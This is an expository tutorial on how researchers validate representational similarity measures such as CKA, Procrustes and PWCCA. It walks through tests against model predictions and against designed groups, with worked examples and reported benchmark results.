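# Validating representational similarity measures: model predictions and designed groups as ground truth

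## What similarity measures compute and why they need an outside check

A representational similarity measure takes the activations (the neurons' outputs) of one layer in each of two neural networks, given the same inputs, and returns a single number for how alike they are. Researchers use such measures to study how networks change during training, how extra width or depth affects them, and how closely a small network trained to imitate a larger one resembles it internally. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), lists more than thirty of these measures.

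Similarity measures often disagree, even on basic questions. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, point out that the measures give different answers about whether deep networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. Anyone who draws conclusions from a similarity score therefore needs a reason to trust the measure. Validating a measure means checking it against pairs of networks whose similarity is known independently of that measure.

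### From a network to a matrix

A neural network passes its input through a chain of layers. If we run $N$ inputs through the network and record the activations at a layer with $D$ neurons, each input gives a row of $D$ numbers. These rows form an $N \times D$ matrix $R$, which is the layer's representation. For example, CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For its 10,000 test images and a layer of 64 neurons, $R$ is 10,000 by 64.

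Running a second network on the same images yields a second matrix $R'$. The rows of the two matrices correspond, since row 17 belongs to the same photograph in both, but the columns do not, because nothing in training ties neuron 17 of one network to neuron 17 of the other. Shuffling the neurons of a layer, and the weights of the next layer to match, even gives a network that computes exactly the same function. The two layers may also differ in width, which leaves some neurons without a partner.

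Some measures search for the right pairing of neurons between two networks. This assumes that each neuron in the first network has a single counterpart in the second, which may not be true. Wang and colleagues (2018) tried a looser match, searching for sets of neurons in two networks such that linear combinations of each set could reproduce the other. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), the largest matching sets in intermediate layers were very small. Kornblith and colleagues nevertheless found that networks with different starting weights arrange the same images in similar ways along their main directions of variation. Most measures compare these overall arrangements.

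### Four measures

Four measures recur in the literature on validation. Before computing any of the first three, one centres each column by subtracting that neuron's average activation over the inputs.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks, gets round the matching problem by comparing inputs with inputs. Within each network, take the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives an $N \times N$ table of similarities between inputs, and the two tables have the same shape however wide the layers are. CKA treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

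$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R') = \frac{\lVert R^\top R'\rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^\top R\rVert_F \, \lVert R'^\top R'\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula no longer contains the large tables because multiplying them entry by entry and summing the products gives the same total as taking the dot product of every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other, squaring each result, and summing the squares. CKA ranges from 0, where no neuron in one layer correlates with any neuron in the other, to 1.

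Orthogonal Procrustes treats each representation as a cloud of $N$ points and turns one cloud until it lies as close as possible to the other. What remains is the distance:

$$d(R,R') = \min_{Q}\,\lVert RQ-R'\rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert R\rVert_F^2+\lVert R'\rVert_F^2-2\,\lVert R^\top R'\rVert_*}$$

The matrix $Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values (explained in the worked example below). Researchers usually divide each representation by its Frobenius norm first, which puts the squared distance between 0 and 2. A larger distance means the representations are less alike, so its sign has to be flipped before comparing it with measures on which higher means more alike.

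Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) builds on a classical statistical method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in the first layer and a weighted sum of the neurons in the second that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It notes the correlation $\rho_1$, then looks for the next best pair among the sums uncorrelated with those already found, and so on. A plain average of these correlations gives mean CCA. PWCCA takes a weighted average instead:

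$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(R,R') = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \lvert\langle h_i, R_{\cdot j}\rangle\rvert$$

In this formula, $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum in the first layer, scaled to unit length, and $R_{\cdot j}$ is the column of neuron $j$. The score gives more weight to a direction $h_i$ if the first layer's neurons vary strongly along it. These weights depend only on the first layer, so swapping the two networks can change the score.

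Jaccard similarity on nearest neighbours drops distances and correlations and keeps only who is close to whom. For each input $i$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in the first representation, $\mathcal{N}(i)$, and in the second, $\mathcal{N}'(i)$. Then divide the number of shared neighbours by the number of inputs that occur in either set, and average over all inputs:

$$J(R,R') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lvert \mathcal{N}(i)\cap \mathcal{N}'(i)\rvert}{\lvert \mathcal{N}(i)\cup \mathcal{N}'(i)\rvert}$$

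With $k=10$ and five shared neighbours, an input scores 5/15, or one third. The user has to choose $k$ and a measure of closeness, most often the cosine of the angle between two rows.

Other families of measures fit a linear regression from one representation to the other. Some compare topological features of the two point clouds, such as the number of connected pieces or holes. Others reduce each representation to a descriptive statistic, such as how evenly its points spread out, and compare the two values.

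### What each measure ignores

A measure ignores, or is invariant to, a change in a representation if the change never affects its scores. The four measures differ more in their invariances than their formulas might suggest. The table adds mean CCA for comparison.

| Measure | Reordering neurons | Rotation or reflection | Rescaling everything equally | Adding a constant to a neuron | Any invertible linear map |
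|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | yes | yes | after normalising | after centring | no |
| PWCCA | yes | second network only | yes | yes | second network only |
| Jaccard (cosine) | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mean CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The entry for PWCCA lists it as unaffected by reordering the neurons, whereas the survey by Klabunde and colleagues marks it as sensitive. Each weight $\alpha_i$ is a sum of contributions from all neurons, so their order does not change it. Rotating the first representation does change the weights, because it alters the individual columns and therefore the absolute values being summed.

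Researchers disagree about how much a similarity measure should ignore. Raghu and colleagues argued for ignoring every invertible linear map when they introduced a variant of CCA in 2017. Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix $A$ and the next layer's weights by $A^{-1}$ leaves the network's output unchanged, so the transformed representation seems as good as the original.

Kornblith and colleagues raised two objections to similarity measures that are unchanged by invertible linear maps. The first is a theorem. Suppose a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and its matrix, with one row per input, has linearly independent rows. Multiplying by a suitable invertible matrix can then turn this representation into any other of the same size with independent rows, even one from a different network. Such a measure must therefore give all these representations the same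 score, so it can't distinguish them. This matters in practice because some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than the training set has examples.

Their other objection is that stretching a direction changes what the network learns, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, learns faster along directions in which the activations vary a lot. Rotating the activations does not change the distribution of paths that training follows, provided the starting weights are drawn from a rotationally symmetric distribution. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that a measure should ignore only rotations and uniform rescaling.

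Ignoring rotation is a reasonable default for ordinary hidden layers, but it is not always appropriate. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues gives the counterexample of word embeddings (vectors that represent words) with interpretable axes, such as one running from "dark" to "bright". Rotating these embeddings destroys the interpretable axes that made them useful, and a measure that ignores rotation cannot detect the loss.

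### A worked disagreement

A small example shows that the measures can give very different scores for the same pair of representations. Any centred representation can be split into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value whose square is proportional to the variance along that direction. In a layer of three neurons with singular values (10, 1, 1), the squares are 100, 1 and 1, so the first direction carries about 98% of the variance. The example compares this layer with a copy that has the two small directions removed, leaving singular values (10, 0, 0).

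Because the surviving direction is the same in both matrices, the formulas collapse to simple arithmetic. CKA multiplies the squared singular values of the two representations direction by direction, adds up the products, and normalises:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100\cdot 100 + 1\cdot 0 + 1\cdot 0}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{100^2}} \approx 0.9999$$

A direction with a tenth of the spread of another contributes only a ten-thousandth as much to the denominator, so losing it barely changes the similarity score.

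To compute the Procrustes distance, we first divide each representation by its Frobenius norm. The original becomes roughly (0.990, 0.099, 0.099) and the reduced version (1, 0, 0). No rotation brings them closer, so the squared distance is the sum of the squared differences, about 0.02 out of a maximum of 2. Like CKA, Procrustes gives the small directions little weight, but it weights them by their squares, whereas CKA in effect uses fourth powers.

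CCA works differently because correlation does not depend on size. The first direction correlates perfectly with itself. The other two have no counterpart in the reduced representation, so the correlations are (1, 0, 0) and their mean is 1/3. This figure depends on dividing by the original width of three, as Ding and colleagues do. Kornblith and colleagues divide by the smaller of the two widths, so their version of mean CCA is 1 if the reduced representation is stored as a single column. If each neuron carries exactly one of the directions, PWCCA is about 0.8 with weights from the full representation and 1 with weights from the reduced one.

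Two further changes to the same starting point show that CCA is not simply the stricter measure. The first shrinks the small directions to a tenth of their size without deleting them, and the second inflates them until all three directions are equal in size.

| Singular values after the change | Linear CKA | Squared Procrustes distance (0 = identical) | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.9999 | 0.016 | 1 |
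| (10, 0, 0) | 0.9999 | 0.020 | 1/3 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 0.59 | 0.63 | 1 |

CKA and Procrustes register a small change from deletion and a large one from inflation, whereas mean CCA registers no change from inflation and a drastic one from deletion. Because the measures rank the two changes in opposite order, no rescaling of the scores could reconcile them. Mean CCA also falls from 1 to 1/3 between the first row and the second, although the two altered representations are almost the same.

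The table omits Jaccard similarity because singular values do not determine which inputs are neighbours. The deletion case is also degenerate when closeness is measured by cosine. All inputs then lie on a single line through the origin, so any two have a cosine of 1 or −1, and every input has many equally near neighbours.

The similarity scores alone cannot show which of these verdicts is right, because that depends on whether the network uses the two small directions. If later layers make no use of them, deleting them is harmless and a CKA of 0.9999 is a fair summary. But if they contain the evidence for a rare class, deleting them causes a serious loss that the score does not reflect. This can happen in practice. When Ding and colleagues deleted small directions from a language model's representations, a simple classifier trained on what remained was less accurate.

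### Two ways to fix a ground truth

A similarity measure's formula determines which differences between representations count, so a check that uses the measure's own scores only repeats that choice. Checking a measure against a criterion invented for it doesn't help much either, because a good result may mean that the measure is good or that its inventors chose a criterion to suit it. In *ReSi*, a benchmark that applies six tests to 24 measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) observe that new measures have often been introduced together with new quality criteria, while earlier criteria went unused.

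Similarity measures lack agreed tests, and a deeper difficulty is that "similar" has many senses. Two image classifiers can have the same accuracy but differ in how well they handle blurred pictures, whether they rely on texture or shape, or what data they learned from. A pair that is close in one respect may be far apart in another, and there is no general ground truth that every measure should reflect. Kornblith and colleagues called measuring similarity between representations "an ill-defined problem". Researchers can still choose one sense of similarity, find cases where they can establish it independently, and check whether a measure agrees. In *ReSi*, Klabunde and colleagues sort these tests into two broad approaches.

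Grounding by prediction takes differences between models' outputs as the ground truth. Its central assumption is that when two models make different predictions, their representations differ too, so a good measure should give lower similarity to pairs of models whose outputs are further apart. Outputs are much easier to compare than hidden layers because their columns have a fixed meaning. If the third column is the probability of "cat" in one classifier, it is the probability of "cat" in the other. Rotating or matching the columns is unnecessary and would hide real differences. For example, a measure that ignores column order would find no difference between a model that gives "cat" a probability of 1 on every picture and a model that gives "dog" a probability of 1 on every picture. One can compare the two models' accuracy, count the inputs on which they predict different classes, or compare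 their predicted probabilities.

Grounding by design takes the ground truth from how the models were made. The experimenter builds groups, for instance five networks trained on correct labels and five trained on random ones, and requires the measure to give two representations from the same group a higher similarity score than two from different groups. For a measure $m$ that increases with similarity, this means $m(R,R^*) < m(R,R')$ whenever $R$ and $R'$ share a group and $R^*$ comes from another. The groups can also consist of layers. Kornblith and colleagues trained several networks of one architecture from different starting weights, and tested whether each layer's closest match in another network was the layer at the same depth. The central assumption is that the representations actually fall into the groups the experimenter intended.

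Both approaches test how a measure ranks pairs, not how large its scores are. This is appropriate because the scales of these measures are largely a matter of convention. The Procrustes distance in the deletion example is 1% of its maximum when squared and 10% when not, but squaring doesn't change the order of any set of pairs.

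## How to build a test against model predictions

A test against model predictions checks whether a measure gives lower similarity scores to pairs of networks that behave more differently. Building one takes four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, such as accuracy on a test set.
2. Collect networks, or layers of networks, that vary in this behaviour.
3. For each pair, compute the difference in behaviour and the similarity of the representations.
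4. Report the rank correlation between the two lists of numbers. The usual choice is Spearman's rho, which replaces each number by its rank and then computes an ordinary correlation. It runs from −1 to 1, with the sign set so that higher is better.

Ding and colleagues proposed this procedure, and Klabunde and colleagues adapted it for two of the six tests in *ReSi*. Their versions differ at every step.

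| Step | Ding and colleagues | Klabunde and colleagues (*ReSi*) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Accuracy of a classifier trained on the layer, or of the whole model on unfamiliar data | Accuracy and individual predictions of the whole model |
| Models | 70 to 140 representations per test, varying in seed, depth or deleted directions | Ten networks that differ only in seed |
| Pairs | Each representation with the most accurate one | All 45 pairs |
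| Layer | Many layers | Last hidden layer |
| Score | Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho |

The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Both versions are still in use. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) scored newly proposed measures on *ReSi* and on Ding and colleagues' test with unfamiliar data.

### Choosing a behaviour

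Ding and colleagues' procedure requires a function $f$ that assigns one number to each representation. One candidate is the accuracy of a probe, a linear classifier trained on a frozen representation. The experimenter records a layer's activations on a labelled dataset, fits the probe to them and measures its accuracy on new items. For language models, Ding and colleagues used two probing tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive and whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

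A probe's accuracy is specific to one layer, so we can use probes to compare different layers of the same network, or a layer before and after deleting some of its directions, even though none of these makes predictions of its own. But the result depends on the probe's task and form. A probe may classify sentiment equally well from two layers that encode different information about grammar. Without a penalty on large weights, the best linear probe is equally accurate after any invertible linear map of the representation, so this ground truth, like mean CCA, is unaffected by stretching the representation.

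Testing against the model's own accuracy requires no extra training, but networks trained in the same way tend to be almost equally accurate. Ding and colleagues trained 100 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. Their accuracy averaged 90.2%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Sampling 10,000 test images gives each model's accuracy a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a new test set might change much of the ranking.

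Accuracy often varies more between models on shifted data, which differ systematically from the training data. Klabunde and colleagues explain in their survey that two models may agree on a test set merely because its items are easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to amplify the differences. For example, McCoy and colleagues released a set of 100 language models in 2020 that all started from the same pretrained copy of BERT, a language model trained on general text, and then learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models perform similarly on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy ranges from 0 to nearly 60% on pairs where the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it.

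When Ding and colleagues test measures against accuracy on shifted data, they still compute the representations on ordinary data. This makes the test hard, because the measure has to detect signs of a difference on inputs where the models behave alike. A measure may therefore score low either because it failed to detect them or because the activations on ordinary data don't contain any.

Outside classification, the behaviour can be a number the model chooses. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) studies models that play games such as dividing a dollar, and measures how differently two models behave by the absolute difference between their choices.

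### Comparing predictions item by item

Accuracy condenses a model's behaviour into one number before the comparison starts. The alternative is to compare the two models' predictions on each item. Let $O$ and $O'$ be the output matrices of two classifiers, with one row for each of $N$ inputs and one column for each class. Each row contains the probabilities that the model assigns to the classes. *ReSi* uses three ways of measuring how far apart two such matrices are. Its first test takes the accuracy difference:

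$$\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}}(O,O') = \lvert \mathrm{acc}(O)-\mathrm{acc}(O')\rvert$$

Its second test uses the other two. Disagreement is the share of inputs on which the models predict different classes:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{dis}}(O,O') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_j O_{i,j}\neq \arg\max_j O'_{i,j}\}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, and $\arg\max_j$ picks the class with the highest probability. The mean Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the probabilities themselves:

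$$\Delta_{\mathrm{JSD}}(O,O') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(O_i\,\Vert\,M_i)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(O'_i\,\Vert\,M_i)\right],\qquad M_i=\tfrac12(O_i+O'_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_j p_j\log(p_j/q_j)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. JSD compares each model's distribution with the average of the two, which makes it symmetric. With natural logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions that share no class. Klabunde and colleagues include an extra factor of one half, which does not change the ranking of pairs.

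Disagreement and JSD can differ greatly on the same item. Suppose one model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both predict "cat", so the item adds nothing to their disagreement, but its JSD is 0.063. If the models instead give "cat" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, they predict different classes and the item counts as a full disagreement, but its JSD is only 0.0002.

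JSD uses more of the output than disagreement does, and it rarely produces ties. Disagreement is always a multiple of $1/N$, so pairs of similar models often tie on a small test set. But JSD also depends on how confident a model is, and confidence can change when the representation doesn't. For example, doubling the weights of the final classifier makes the probabilities more extreme but leaves the last hidden layer unchanged. This doesn't affect disagreement if the classifier has no constant terms, or if they are doubled too. Unlike accuracy, neither JSD nor disagreement requires correct labels.

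Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, use a broader set of output comparisons. Some compare confusion matrices, which record how often a model mistakes each class for each other class. Others look only at which items the two models get right. One of these is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often both be right by chance:

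$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}},\qquad c_{\mathrm{exp}}=p\,p'+(1-p)(1-p')$$

The observed agreement $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the share of items that both models get right or both get wrong. The expected agreement $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is what two models with accuracies $p$ and $p'$ would reach if their errors were independent. Kappa is most useful when the models differ widely in accuracy, since accuracy alone then strongly affects how often they agree.

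### An example with 100 items

Suppose three classifiers label the same 100 items, each belonging to one of two classes. Model A misclassifies items 1–10, model B items 11–20, and model C items 1–15, so A and B are 90% accurate and C is 85% accurate. Because there are only two classes, two models disagree on an item exactly when one is right and the other is wrong.

| Pair | Accuracy difference | Disagreement | Cohen's kappa (higher = more alike) |
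|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0 points | 20% | −0.11 |
| A–C | 5 points | 5% | 0.77 |
| B–C | 5 points | 15% | 0.32 |

A and B are the most similar pair by accuracy but the least similar by disagreement, because they have no errors in common. Their negative kappa means that their errors overlap less than expected by chance. A and C differ in accuracy, but C makes all of A's mistakes and only five more.

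The choice of ground truth can therefore reverse a measure's test result. Suppose a measure ranks A–C as the most similar pair, followed by B–C and then A–B. Its rank correlation is 1 with disagreement but −0.87 with accuracy difference.

Accuracy difference and disagreement are not entirely independent of each other. If two models have error rates $e$ and $e'$, then for any number of classes

$$\lvert e-e'\rvert \;\le\; \Delta_{\mathrm{dis}} \;\le\; e+e'.$$

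The lower bound holds because the less accurate model's extra errors must fall on items that the other model gets right. The upper bound holds because two models can only disagree where at least one is wrong. A large accuracy difference therefore guarantees a large disagreement, but two models that are both 90% accurate may disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of the items. This is a reason to use *ReSi*'s second test, which Klabunde and colleagues describe as a finer-grained and potentially more robust signal than accuracy.

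### Collecting the models

If all the models behave alike, there is no order for a measure to reproduce. Ding and colleagues accordingly call diversity in the chosen behaviour the crucial feature of a model set. They create it in several ways:

- **Depth and seed.** They take all 12 layers of ten BERT models pretrained from different seeds, which gives 120 representations. Accuracy on the probing tasks varies strongly with depth.
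- **Deleted directions and seed.** From one layer of each of the ten models, they remove between none and nearly all of the 768 directions, smallest first, in 14 degrees. This gives 140 representations for each layer they examine.
- **Seed alone.** They use whole models with different seeds, including the 100 released by McCoy and colleagues, and take accuracy on shifted data as the behaviour.

In *ReSi*, by contrast, Klabunde and colleagues vary only the seed in their prediction tests, to exclude confounders as far as possible. A confounder here is anything that affects both the representations and the outputs and so creates a correlation between them. For example, if a test used five wide networks and five less accurate narrow ones, a measure that responded only to layer width would score well, because pairs of unequal width would also differ more in accuracy. Width can't explain a high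 score when all ten networks have the same architecture, data and settings.

Varying only the seed produces a narrow range of behaviour. Small differences are harder to rank, and a low correlation may mean that there was little to detect. Klabunde and colleagues had this problem with BERT because fine-tuning, the further training on a specific task, changes the model relatively little, whatever the seed. They therefore started from copies of BERT that had been pretrained with different seeds. A measure that correctly ranks models differing only in their seeds may still fail to compare two architectures, or two networks trained on different data.

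Bo and colleagues chose a varied set of models over a tightly controlled one. Their 19 image models include convolutional networks and transformers, trained with and without labels. They also included untrained versions of some of them. To make the models' predictions comparable, they trained a new linear classifier on each model's activations and compared the results on 17 datasets, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. Such a set covers far more of the comparisons researchers want to make. But a measure can get much of its score from one easy contrast, such as trained against untrained networks, so the test gives weaker evidence of whether the measure can order the trained networks among themselves. Bo and colleagues also acknowledge that their ground truth assumes a particular way of reading behaviour out of a representation, and that a different kind of readout might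 change which models count as similar.

### Choosing the pairs

Ding and colleagues compare every representation with a single reference, the most accurate one. The difference in behaviour is how far each representation's accuracy falls below the reference's. They test whether representations further from the reference also perform worse.

The most accurate representation serves as the reference because a weak one could give misleading results. A model with low accuracy may differ from the accurate models and differ even more from other weak models, which make different mistakes. If the reference were weak, the models most dissimilar to it could therefore be those with the same accuracy.

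The difference in accuracy between a reference model and another model approximates their disagreement best when the reference is nearly perfect. If the reference errs on 2% of the items and the other model on 30%, their accuracies differ by 28 points and they must disagree on between 28% and 32% of the items. If both err on 30%, their accuracies are equal, but they can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 60% of the items. The argument for using accuracy difference is therefore much weaker for McCoy and colleagues' models on the misleading sentence pairs, where even the best model gets more than 40% wrong.

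*ReSi* compares all pairs of models. Ten models give $10\cdot 9/2=45$ comparisons, whereas a single reference would give nine, so this design gets more out of networks that are expensive to train. It also keeps the whole result from depending on one model's peculiarities. However, each model appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations, which complicates any significance test. Two models may also be equally accurate but make different mistakes, a problem that using a single accurate reference reduces. Disagreement and JSD capture these differences, so they suit an all-pairs design better than accuracy does.

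### Choosing the layer

In its prediction tests, *ReSi* compares representations only at the last hidden layer, which the final classifier uses directly to make predictions. Later layers can enlarge or remove differences found at an earlier layer, so those differences are less closely related to differences in predictions. Even at the last hidden layer, two models' outputs may differ because of their final classifiers rather than their representations.

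With this restriction, the tests don't show how well the measures work on middle layers, which researchers also compare. Klabunde and colleagues suggest extending the tests by training probes on an earlier layer and checking whether they show the same pattern of behaviour as the full models. In their tests with shifted data, Ding and colleagues instead pair the whole model's accuracy with each layer's representation and average the correlations over the layers. The correlations for individual layers can show which ones carry information about the behaviour, but a low correlation at an early layer does not necessarily mean the measure is flawed.

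Language models produce a row of activations for every token (a word or part of a word), but the measures need one row per input, so the tester must also choose how to select or combine the rows. Using all tokens would give long texts more weight and make the computation much slower. For BERT, *ReSi* uses the activations of the special token used by the final classifier, then repeats the comparison with the average over all tokens. The special token stays closest to the prediction, but averaging gives the other tokens a more direct influence.

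### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding and colleagues use two terms from statistical testing to describe what a good measure should do. It should have sensitivity, which means responding to changes that affect behaviour, and specificity, which means not responding to changes that don't.

They first checked specificity and sensitivity informally. For specificity, they tested whether layers at the same depth in two networks that differed only in seed were close, relative to the distances between layers within one network. For sensitivity, they deleted a layer's directions, smallest first, until its distance from the original exceeded the typical distance between two seeds. They then checked how much accuracy a probe had lost by that point. With a sensitive measure, the distance should pass that threshold before the loss becomes large.

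Both checks treat differences between seeds as unimportant, which is not always true. McCoy and colleagues' models differ only in the seed used for fine-tuning, yet some fail completely on sentence pairs that others often get right. A measure that gives a large distance between two such models may be correct. Rank correlation with a measured behaviour avoids this assumption because a difference between seeds counts only as far as it changes the behaviour.

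A single correlation can reflect both sensitivity and specificity if the models vary in more than one way. In the set of 120 BERT layers, depth strongly affects the probe's accuracy, while the seed has only a weak effect. A measure that responds too much to the seed will assign a larger distance to two equally accurate layers from different networks than to two layers from the same network whose accuracies differ greatly. These specificity errors lower the correlation.

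The set with deleted directions shows why the mixture matters. Within a single network, deleting more directions always lowers CKA and mean CCA and raises the Procrustes distance. If the probe's accuracy also falls steadily, all three measures order the versions perfectly, even if CKA falls only from 0.9999 to 0.9998. The correlation therefore can't show that a measure barely changes with deletion. Adding other seeds to the set can show this, because the measure must then rank a damaged copy of the reference against an intact layer from another network, and a measure that barely changes with deletion will place the damaged copy too close to the reference.

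### Why a good measure scores below 1

Ding and colleagues expect even a good measure to have a correlation well below 1 on any single test. A measure should capture every important way in which representations vary, but $f$ captures only one. For example, two networks may judge sentiment equally well but handle negation differently. A measure that correctly detects this difference scores lower on a test based on sentiment.

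If networks differ in four unrelated respects that vary equally, and a measure returns the sum of the four differences, a test that records only one of them will have a Pearson correlation of $1/\sqrt{4}=0.5$ with the measure. The rank correlation will usually be similar. If the networks differed in only two respects, the correlation would be about 0.7. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that networks can also behave alike while their representations differ. This lowers the correlation further.

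Defining the dissimilarity of two representations as their difference in the chosen behaviour would give a perfect correlation. Feng and colleagues did something close to this in 2020, using accuracy on a handful of probing tasks. Ding and colleagues object that a few probes may not capture all the differences between representations. A measure computed from the activations can also point to differences in behaviour that nobody has tested. Ding and colleagues therefore look for a measure that correlates consistently well with many different behaviours, rather than one that comes close to 1 on a single test.

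## What tests against predictions have found

Similarity measures have tracked behaviour best when the networks or layers compared differed a lot. When representations came from different depths, had lost some of their directions, or belonged to very different networks, the better measures correlated with behaviour at roughly 0.4 to 0.9. The correlations were mostly weak when networks differed only in seed and behaved much alike, and a measure that did well on one architecture often failed on another.

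Experiments from before 2025 used BERT and image classifiers that are small by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence about today's largest models. They are still worth knowing because later benchmarks reuse their procedures and sometimes their models.

### The first checks on BERT (2021)

Ding and colleagues began with the two informal checks described above. To test specificity, they took five pairs of BERT models pretrained from different seeds and measured the distance from each layer of one model to every layer of both. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of the first model was further from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer of its own network, so changing the seed had more effect than even large differences in depth. CKA did better, with the two seventh layers closer together than layers 7 and 4, or 7 and 10, of a single model. Procrustes made this distinction only for layers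 four or five steps apart.

To test sensitivity, they deleted directions from BERT's last layer until its distance from the original passed a threshold set by comparing two seeds. A sentiment probe was 80% accurate on the intact layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Measure | Directions deleted before the distance exceeded the threshold | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
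| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Measured by CKA, the damaged layer stayed closer to the original than an intact layer from another seed was, until the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. This happens because CKA gives heavy weight to the largest directions.

The specificity and sensitivity checks rank the measures in opposite order. CKA was the most specific and least sensitive, while PWCCA was the most sensitive and least specific. Neither check shows which weakness matters more, so Ding and colleagues used rank correlations with measured behaviour.

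### Four benchmarks

The table gives Spearman's rho for each of Ding and colleagues' tests. Where they tested several layers separately, the value is the average over layers. The image networks are ResNet-14 models, small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth and seed, BERT | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
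| Depth and seed, BERT | Probe: sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Depth and seed, image networks | Probe: 100 classes of objects | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Depth and seed, image networks | Probe: house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Deleted directions and seed, BERT | Probe: sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, smaller BERT | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
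| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, smaller BERT | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed, image networks | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

PWCCA has no scores for the image networks because their layers had more neurons than there were inputs.

The tests on depth and on deleted directions confirm the informal checks. PWCCA ranks last in the depth test on BERT. CKA ranks last in the test on deleted directions, and it trails most at BERT's final layer, where it scores 0.77, compared with 0.93 for Procrustes and 0.96 for PWCCA. At layer 10, all three score between 0.82 and 0.87.

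Mean CCA also averages about 0.75 on deleted directions, well below PWCCA, although both use the same correlations. The difference must come from PWCCA's weights, which reduce the effect of losing a tiny direction.

The test on fine-tuning seeds used McCoy and colleagues' 100 models. All three measures correlated with accuracy on misleading sentence pairs, even though the representations came from ordinary pairs. Part of the variation they measured across seeds therefore reflected real differences in behaviour.

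CKA's score depends heavily on the layer. At layer 7, in the middle of the network, it scores 0.66, marginally ahead of Procrustes and PWCCA. At layer 12, the last layer, it scores only 0.19, while Procrustes scores 0.47 and PWCCA 0.57. Ding and colleagues resampled the 100 models 2,000 times to check whether such gaps could be due to chance. In layers 8 to 12, PWCCA scored significantly higher than Procrustes, and Procrustes significantly higher than CKA. The earlier layers showed no consistent order.

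Ding and colleagues presented the tests in the last three rows of the table as a challenge for future measures. For the two language tests, they combined ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds to get 100 models. For the image test, they measured the accuracy of 100 networks on 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. The average of 0.06 combines positive and negative correlations. The correlation for Procrustes ranges from 0.17 for one kind of noise to −0.23 for altered contrast, and CKA shows a similar pattern.

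They suggested two reasons for the low scores. Accuracy varied less between these models than between McCoy and colleagues', which is a property of the test rather than of the measures. It may also be harder to account for two sources of randomness at once.

Averaged over the six language tests, Procrustes scores 0.58, CKA 0.56 and PWCCA 0.54. These gaps are small, and Procrustes scores highest on only one test. The case for Procrustes is that it never scores far below the best measure, whereas CKA does so on deleted directions and PWCCA on BERT's layers.

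### Ablation and a wider range of image models (2024)

A probe shows what information can be read from a layer, but the rest of the network may not use it. An ablation test checks this by disabling part of the network and recording how the network's performance changes. If disabling some neurons sharply lowers accuracy, a good measure should give the damaged layer a low similarity to the intact one. Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, applied this test to convolutional image networks, whose layers often have very many neurons. They concluded that interpretability methods, which try to explain what happens inside a network, will work better if they use similarity measures evaluated in this way.

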